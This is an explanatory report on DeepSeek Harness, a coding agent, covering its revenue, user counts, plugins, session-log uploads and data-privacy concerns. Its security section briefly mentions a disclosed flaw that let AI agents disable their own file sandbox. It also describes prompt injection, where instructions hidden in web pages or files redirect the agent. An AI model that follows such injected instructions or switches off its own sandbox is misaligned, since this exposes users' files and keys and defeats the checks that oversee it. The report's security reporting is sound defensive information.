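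The annualised figure and the seven-month total can both be true only if revenue rose very quickly. Annualised revenue of $400 million is about $33 million a month, nearly half of what DeepSeek earned in all seven months. The annualised figure may also be based on a few unusually good weeks. DeepSeek still made a net loss, and Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year was about 230 times DeepSeek's in seven months.

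The new money means DeepSeek can afford to give the harness away and keep its prices low for some time. The loss doesn't show that DeepSeek sells tokens below cost, because the company also pays for research and for training new models.

### Daily users

DeepSeek first published user numbers for the harness on 5 November and repeated them on X three days later. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Harness Releases DAU Data for First Time, Topping 1.5 Million* (2026) gives daily active users for three separate weeks:

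| Week ending | Daily active users | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | 271,000 | |
| 7 October | 429,000 | 58% in one week |
| 4 November | 1,540,000 | 259% in four weeks |

DeepSeek released the desktop app on 29 September, so it was available for only two days of the first week. The second week fell during China's National Day holiday, when many people were off work. Usage might have been higher in a normal working week, which would make the growth in October look less steep.

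The number of users rose by 468% between the first and last weeks, to 5.7 times the original figure, in five weeks. *DeepSeek Harness active users quadruple as plugin ecosystem expands* (Chang, 2026) reported that it had more than quadrupled in less than three months. That is true but understates the speed, because the three months are roughly the time since the August release, for which DeepSeek gave no user count.

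DoNews' *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，插件生态超3.5万个* (2026) reports growth of 545% since the desktop release, but this could refer to users or tokens. If it refers to users, the starting figure was about 239,000, which might be the count for a single day rather than a week. If it refers to tokens, they rose from about 14 trillion a day to 92 trillion. DoNews generated the article automatically, so its wording isn't reliable evidence of what DeepSeek meant.

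DeepSeek counted only people who used the harness with its own API. A Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *DeepSeek’s AI Agent Platform Hits 1.54 Million Daily Users* (2026), describes them as users connecting to DeepSeek's servers. The count excludes anyone who runs Claude or GPT in the harness, buys access to a DeepSeek model from another company, or runs one on their own hardware. The total number of users is therefore higher, but nobody has published an estimate of it.

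DeepSeek didn't define "active", so one short request or an unattended scheduled task might be enough to count. The figures include office work and research as well as coding, and no outside auditor has checked them.

### Sixty million tokens per user

DeepSeek said that users of the harness consumed about 92 trillion tokens a day. That is about 60 million tokens a day for each of the 1.54 million users, which would be 45 million English words at 0.75 words per token. Zhang (2026) makes the same per-user token estimate in *DeepSeek Harness reports over 1.5 million daily active users*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

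An agent can use that many tokens because it resends the record of its work with each request. Suppose the record starts at 10,000 tokens, grows by 2,000 at each step and is never shortened. After 240 steps, the requests total 59.8 million input tokens, although the final record is only 488,000 tokens long. One such job a day, or about six of the sessions priced above, would be enough to reach that level of use.

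The high average daily use per user is harder to explain. Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Zhang that the figure suggests people are moving from single questions to long tasks that agents carry out alone. Subagents and scheduled tasks would add to the total. A company account shared by a team could also count as one user.

A few very heavy users could also account for most of the average. If one user in ten consumed 500 million tokens a day and the rest consumed 11 million each, the average would still be about 60 million. DeepSeek did not publish the median, which would show how much a typical user consumes, or the share of tokens that came from the cache.

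At DeepSeek's figure of 92 trillion tokens a day, DeepSeek Harness would process about 644 trillion a week. All the models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, together processed about a third of that, 210 trillion, in the week from 2 to 8 November, according to public OpenRouter data cited by Zhang. This doesn't disprove DeepSeek's figure, because most large customers don't need an intermediary.

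OpenRouter's data supports the claim that demand was rising. Weekly use of DeepSeek's October version of V4.1 Flash grew from 33.6 trillion tokens to 56 trillion in two weeks, and it became the most used model on the service. Some of this growth probably came from people switching from the September version.

These tokens bring in less money than one might expect from their number. Six of the example sessions cost about 70 cents with V4.1 Flash off-peak. If every user spent that much each day, DeepSeek would earn roughly $1.1 million a day, or about $400 million a year. This estimate is rough, since peak prices would raise it and free credits or a smaller share of output would lower it. The yearly figure is about equal to DeepSeek's entire annualised revenue in July, but only about 3% of the $14 billion reported for Claude Code in June.

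### Stars, downloads and Claude Code's numbers

By early November the harness had 277,376 stars on GitHub, according to Amplifying. It collected more than half of them, about 152,000, in its first five days. Most of the user growth DeepSeek reported came much later, after the desktop app, so the stars would have predicted it poorly.

Amplifying also counted 826,548 downloads in a week from npm, the public library programmers use to install the command-line version. That is lower than the number of daily users, which is possible because people who use the desktop app don't need npm and those who have already installed the software don't download it every day. Automated systems, however, can download the same package many times.

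Among the coding agents that Amplifying tracks, DeepSeek Harness has 15.7% of the GitHub stars but only 1.4% of the npm downloads. It seems to have attracted much more attention than regular use among programmers who install tools through npm. But Amplifying gives the same figure for the latest week, the highest week and the four-week average, so it probably had only one week of data, which can't show a trend.

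Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a daily user count for Claude Code, and the available numbers measure its revenue or its estimated share of code on GitHub. The closest comparison is with OpenAI's Codex, which had more than 20 million weekly users soon after the harness came out. A weekly count includes people who use a product only once or twice a week, so it is higher than a daily count for the same product, but probably not by enough to explain this gap.

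DeepSeek also has larger competitors in China. Zhang cites estimates by the research firm QuestMobile that Tencent's WorkBuddy, an agent for office work, had 32.4 million monthly users in September, Baidu's Dazi 9.8 million, Alibaba's Qwen Office 7.9 million and ByteDance's Doubao Work 2 million. Monthly counts are higher than weekly ones, so DeepSeek Harness could already be ahead of Doubao Work, but it is unlikely to be close to WorkBuddy. DeepSeek still benefits from WorkBuddy's success, since DeepSeek lists WorkBuddy as an official partner that supports V4.1 Flash.

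### Plugins and the planned marketplace

DeepSeek said other developers had made about 35,000 plugins for the harness by early November. It also said about 60% of active users had created or installed at least one, which would be more than 900,000 people.

Koishi, the chatbot framework that also runs on Cordis, has a little over 4,000 community plugins after several years. The comparison favors DeepSeek because a user of its harness can have the agent write a plugin with a one-sentence request. Many of the harness's 35,000 plugins may be small personal tools like the timer in DeepSeek's demonstration. DeepSeek did not report how many people use each plugin or how many still work after updates, and Amplifying warns that their reliability varies.

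DeepSeek plans an official marketplace where developers can publish plugins. It is also preparing a programme to support them with free tokens, technical discussions and promotion of their work. The tokens cost DeepSeek little and give developers a reason to build and test plugins with its own models.

TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026) adds that DeepSeek is working on the stability, compatibility and security of the interfaces that plugins use. Stability matters especially for a marketplace because an update that breaks an interface could disable thousands of plugins at once. As of 9 November, plugin authors could only fill in a form to express interest in the support programme.

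## Security and the upload of session logs, August to December 2026

People who use DeepSeek Harness give it access to their files, and often to the passwords and keys stored among them. They have to trust the company that runs the model, DeepSeek as the maker of the harness, and the author of every plugin they install.

The company that runs the model receives the text of every request, including the contents of files the agent has opened. A customer list, for example, goes to DeepSeek if the user has chosen DeepSeek's API, and to Anthropic if the user has chosen Claude. Users can't see what happens to the data after that. Anthropic alleged in September that DeepSeek had passed some customers' requests to Claude without telling them.

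DeepSeek makes the harness, so it also decides what the agent may open, what the session log contains and where the log goes. Users can check this because the code is open source. Few will, but anyone who does can warn the others.

A user who runs an open model on their own computer doesn't have to trust a model provider, but still has to trust the harness and its plugins. Some data may still leave the computer. For example, when Ollama, a program for running open models, automatically sets up DeepSeek Harness, it also switches on a web search that uses Ollama's cloud service.

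Researchers disclosed serious flaws in the harness in August and September, including one in the sandbox, and the fixed npm releases start at version 0.1.2-alpha.2, according to *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026), from the security news site The Hacker News.

### Plugins and permission settings

A plugin runs with the permissions of the person who started the harness, so it can usually open that person's files. The sandbox doesn't prevent this, because it covers the commands that the agent runs, not the plugins. Cordis blocks ordinary plugins from services they haven't declared, but a malicious plugin can bypass this restriction.

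In late August, Rhea, who later tested Super-Agent, wrote a probe plugin to see how much it could access, and ran more than 20 of the most downloaded plugins overnight. Read Only, the strictest permission setting, did not restrict plugins, so it gave little protection to someone trying an unknown one. An installed plugin could read the user's API key.

According to Atlas Cloud, the harness keeps API keys in a separate credentials file, and the settings file contains only a reference to each key. People who share their settings therefore won't publish a key by accident, but this doesn't hide the keys from code that runs under the same user account.

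The default setting, Workspace Write, limits only what the agent can change. DeepSeek wrote in its August documentation, quoted by The Hacker News, that "reads and network access are not confined," so the agent could also read data and send it over the internet.

That combination is risky when an agent reads text from strangers. A web page or a downloaded file can contain instructions aimed at the model, a trick called prompt injection. DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* warns that the agent may follow such instructions even when they conflict with the user's task.

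DeepSeek first recommends running the harness in a virtual machine or container with limited privileges, where the agent and its plugins can normally reach only the files the user puts there. It also advises users to keep confidential information from the agent and to require human approval for any action that could change a lot. These precautions are sensible for programmers but much less realistic for the office workers DeepSeek wanted to attract with its desktop app. Most of them don't know how to set up a container, and their spreadsheets may be confidential.

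### Who checks the plugins

In August, anyone could list a plugin for DeepSeek Harness by adding a tag to a project on GitHub. The project didn't need DeepSeek's approval or any connection to the harness. Rhea found that the fourth result under the tag was a CV builder from 2020, six years older than the harness.

Rhea searched DeepSeek's code and documentation and found no official plugin directory, no list of recommended plugins and no channel for reporting security problems. There were also no digital signatures, which would let users check who published a plugin and whether anyone had altered it. DeepSeek's policy, on its website, does include an email address for reporting vulnerabilities but doesn't describe a process for dealing with a harmful plugin.

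One volunteer went through the tagged projects and published 1,883 rejections. About 93% were for projects the harness couldn't install as plugins. Rhea randomly sampled 50 rejected projects and found only one that was practically empty. The others contained real software, such as desktop launchers, or incorrectly packaged plugins. This is evidence of clutter rather than widespread malware, but checking whether a plugin installs is much easier than checking what it does afterwards.

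Users were already choosing plugins through dsh-market, a plugin store written by an outside developer. It was the most downloaded plugin, with 159,327 downloads a week, about a quarter as many as the harness's main package. The store made plugins easier to find and install, but its users also had to trust its author. Anthropic ran an official collection of 2,282 plugins for Claude Code at the time.

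DeepSeek tells users to install only reviewed plugins from trusted sources. Without an official review, users have to review plugins themselves or find someone else who has. DeepSeek's planned marketplace could help, but Amplifying lists its details as pending. DeepSeek has not published the checks a plugin will have to pass, so it is too early to assume that it will vet each one.

### What the harness sends to DeepSeek

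When DeepSeek released the harness in August, it wrote in its *Data Processing Statement* (2026) that the harness normally keeps data on the user's own computer and sends it to DeepSeek's server only if the user agrees. This applies to conversations, tool calls, attachments, file paths, results, runtime logs and API keys.

The promise can't cover the text a cloud model needs in order to answer, because the harness has to send that text to whoever runs the model. DeepSeek does tell users in its statement that outside models, web tools and plugins may upload data under their own providers' rules. A reader could still reasonably conclude that DeepSeek would not collect session logs unless the user agreed.

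By early October, the harness was uploading session logs by default when it used DeepSeek's own API. voluntas (2026) called this default rather frightening in *DeepSeek Harness を fork して使っている話* ("Forking and using DeepSeek Harness"). voluntas's company, the Japanese software firm Shiguredo (時雨堂), used the harness but had switched off the upload in its own version of the code.

A plugin called dsh-session-log-deepseek uploads the session logs. It attaches a field with up to 8 MiB of log data to every model request, as Faisal reports in *DeepSeek Harness Blamed for $1M Crypto Theft After Uploading Session Logs* (2026), citing the project's documentation. DeepSeek warns in the same documentation that the field may expose the working folder, copies of the system prompt, and what the user and the model wrote.

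The 8 MiB limit is large enough for most sessions. It allows about 8.4 million characters of plain English text, or 2.1 million tokens at four characters per token, which is twice the context window of DeepSeek's V4 models. The log's formatting takes up some of the space, but a single request could still contain the record of a long day's work.

A security researcher known as ScarletKc tested the upload in version 0.2.2-rc.5 by reading the program's code and watching its network traffic. The harness sent conversation histories, system prompts, the contents of files its tools had opened, command results, and information about the project folder. The test is good evidence of what leaves the computer because it doesn't depend on DeepSeek's own description, but it doesn't show what happens to the data on DeepSeek's servers.

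Much of this material would reach DeepSeek even without the upload. If the agent opens a settings file that contains a database password, the password becomes part of a tool result, which the harness includes in the next ordinary request so that the model can read it. The session log contains a second copy, and turning off the upload keeps only that copy from DeepSeek.

But the log can add information, because it keeps older events even after the harness shortens a model input that has grown too long. It also records each step in order, which would make it more useful than separate requests for finding out why an agent failed. The upload would therefore give DeepSeek the records of failures that Wang thought it could use to train its next model, though this doesn't show that DeepSeek trains on them.

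DeepSeek's API terms neither permit nor rule out training on customers' data, according to *Does DeepSeek Train on API Data?*, a personal blog post by cncsmonster. People who use the DeepSeek chatbot can opt out of training, but API customers have no such option. cncsmonster advises them to assume that DeepSeek does train on their data. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to send, but the terms aren't evidence of whether DeepSeek trains on it.

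DeepSeek can also receive data from the harness in other ways:

| Data | When DeepSeek receives it | Default | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's input | With every request to DeepSeek's API | Always on | Use another provider or a local model |
| Session log | With every request to DeepSeek's API | On | Disable the session-log plugin |
| Telemetry logs | When the user turns on telemetry | Off | Leave telemetry off |
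| Anonymised settings and project lists | When DeepSeek wants to fix faults or improve the product | Unclear | Disable reporting or change its address |

The telemetry row comes from SigNoz, which makes monitoring software. Telemetry and the session-log upload use different plugins, so a user who sees that telemetry is off could wrongly conclude that the harness sends no logs to DeepSeek. The last row comes from the August statement and may describe the same telemetry system.

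Users can disable the session-log plugin with one line in the configuration. If they later turn the upload back on, it resumes from where it stopped, according to the documentation Faisal cites. If someone turns it off on Monday, lets the agent read a private file on Tuesday, and turns it back on in the same session on Wednesday, Tuesday's events may therefore go to DeepSeek. It is safer to leave the upload off and start a new session for anything sensitive.

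The default upload is hard to reconcile with the August statement. DeepSeek may have introduced the upload later, or it may count acceptance of its terms as consent. By early October, DeepSeek had a separate privacy policy and terms of use for the harness on its product page, so the August wording may no longer apply. Even if the newer terms permit the upload, few users are likely to know about it, so their consent would mean little.

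### The stolen cryptocurrency

The controversy over the upload grew on 29 November, when a developer known as 0xAA, the founder of WTF Academy, published an investigation into the theft of a friend's cryptocurrency. The friend, who posts as Lee, had kept a wallet's private key in a local file named ".env", where programmers often store passwords and other settings. A private key is the secret that lets its holder spend the money in a wallet. Lee said DeepSeek Harness had processed the file without hiding the key.

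Faisal reports that Lee first put the losses at about $500,000 across 15 to 20 wallets, and later at close to $1 million. The money went to an address ending in 8c9a. Lee suspected the session-log upload and asked other victims whether they had used the same software.

Nobody has shown that the key left Lee's computer in a session log, or that whoever took the money got the key from DeepSeek. ScarletKc's test showed that the harness uploads the contents of files it has opened, which makes it plausible that the key was uploaded, but the test is not evidence that the thief got it from DeepSeek. The thief could also have got the key through malware, a malicious plugin, a copy of the project stored online, or another program that read the same file.

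A private key normally controls one wallet address, so a thief who stole from several wallets probably had several keys or a master key that generates the others. The upload could explain all the losses if the file the agent opened contained a master key, but not if it contained only an ordinary key to one wallet.

Lee's local session log should show whether the agent opened the file and whether the key was in the result, because the harness records the result of every tool call. If the key wasn't there, the upload is an unlikely cause of the theft. If it was, and Lee was using DeepSeek's API, the key would also have reached DeepSeek in the ordinary model request, so switching off the log upload would not have kept it from DeepSeek. Investigators would still have to find out how the thief got it.

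DeepSeek had not commented publicly on the theft by 3 December, when Faisal's article appeared, and no change to the default had been reported. Knowing how long DeepSeek keeps the logs and who can read them would help users judge the risk, even if the theft had nothing to do with the harness.

Security specialists advise users to disable the upload and replace any passwords or keys that an agent may have read. Cryptocurrency owners should move their money to a new wallet, because they can't change the private key of an existing one. This is worth doing even though the cause of Lee's loss is unknown, because the effort is small compared with the possible loss.

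### Claude Code's data rules

Claude Code users also send their code to a company's servers, usually Anthropic's. The main difference is what each company promises to do with the data.

Anthropic commits not to train its models on data from paid API customers, according to cncsmonster. DeepSeek makes no equivalent commitment. This gives a company with valuable private code a strong reason to prefer Anthropic's API, although the company still has to trust Anthropic to keep its word.

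The rules are less strict for individuals. An archived version of Anthropic's general privacy policy lists user-provided data among its training sources. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking people on its free and individual paid plans to choose whether it could train on their conversations, including their Claude Code sessions. A programmer with a personal subscription should therefore check that setting rather than assume that the API commitment applies.

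Employers can also have access to Claude Code sessions. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) describes Anthropic's Compliance API, which lets companies read their employees' Claude Code transcripts and check what an agent read or did. The API doesn't cover other companies' models, so an employer that relies on it would miss the work of a developer who had connected Claude Code to DeepSeek.

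Because users can mix the harnesses and models, the name of the program isn't enough to tell them where their data goes:

| Harness and model | Company that receives the model's input | Session-log upload to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness with DeepSeek's API | DeepSeek | On by default |
| DeepSeek Harness with a DeepSeek model from another host | The host | Not expected |
| DeepSeek Harness with Claude | Anthropic | Not expected |
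| Claude Code with DeepSeek's API | DeepSeek | No |
| Claude Code with Claude | Anthropic | No |

"Not expected" is an inference from voluntas' description of the upload as a feature of DeepSeek's official API. A company that relies on the upload not happening should still disable the plugin and check the network traffic, as ScarletKc did.

### Government limits and the case for DeepSeek's models

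Official concern about DeepSeek began before the harness existed. In February 2025, after researchers linked its chatbot to the state-owned phone company China Mobile, Fortune (2025) quoted Stewart Baker, a former senior US security official. He thought DeepSeek raised all the concerns people had about TikTok, with more sensitive information at stake. A coding agent can collect even more, because it reads files that people wouldn't paste into a chatbot.

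DeepSeek's general privacy policy names a company in Hangzhou, China, as responsible for personal data. When Anthropic restricted Chinese-owned customers, it cited the legal risk that the Chinese state could demand a company's data. That risk therefore applies to anyone who uses DeepSeek's API, whether or not the Chinese government has ever asked for a coding session.

Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, and Australia banned the company's products from federal government devices the following month. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes concerns about data security, privacy and censorship but does not tell the public to stop using DeepSeek.

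The Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models on 20 November 2026. They found that startups and large companies are adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

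The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. Their report is not a law, so it doesn't stop American companies from using DeepSeek's models, but a firm that hopes to win federal contracts may not want to build its software on a model it might have to replace.

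A ban on the models would restrict more than a ban on DeepSeek's API, because the weights are open and an American company can use the models on its own computers or through an American host without sending its code to China. When R1 was new, Digiday's *A deep(er) dive into DeepSeek’s privacy policies* reported that some experts thought companies could use the model safely on their own machines or on servers in the United States and Europe, and saw more risk in DeepSeek's API, app and website. The search company Perplexity said it ran R1 only in American and European data centres.

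A locally hosted model could still have weaknesses or political biases from its training, and it is hard to find them all by testing. Local hosting also doesn't resolve the House chairs' concern about dependence, because a company that builds its products around Chinese models may rely on Chinese developers for the next version.

Shiguredo's experience shows why companies accept these drawbacks. It pays for a team plan with Ollama's cloud service and gives all its staff unlimited use of V4.1 Flash. voluntas writes that the model works very well with DeepSeek Harness and that, with repeated automated code reviews, it is not particularly different from Claude Opus 4.8. This is one user's impression, and Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's newest Opus model. voluntas also uses Opus 5.5 but keeps returning to DeepSeek's model because it is fast, cheap and reasonably capable.

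Ollama's service produced more than 600 tokens a second at its fastest, probably because few other people were using it. At that speed, the 100,000 output tokens in the price-comparison example would take less than three minutes. Shiguredo gets this speed without sending its code to DeepSeek's API. Its modified harness also keeps the session-log upload off if an employee later connects to that API.
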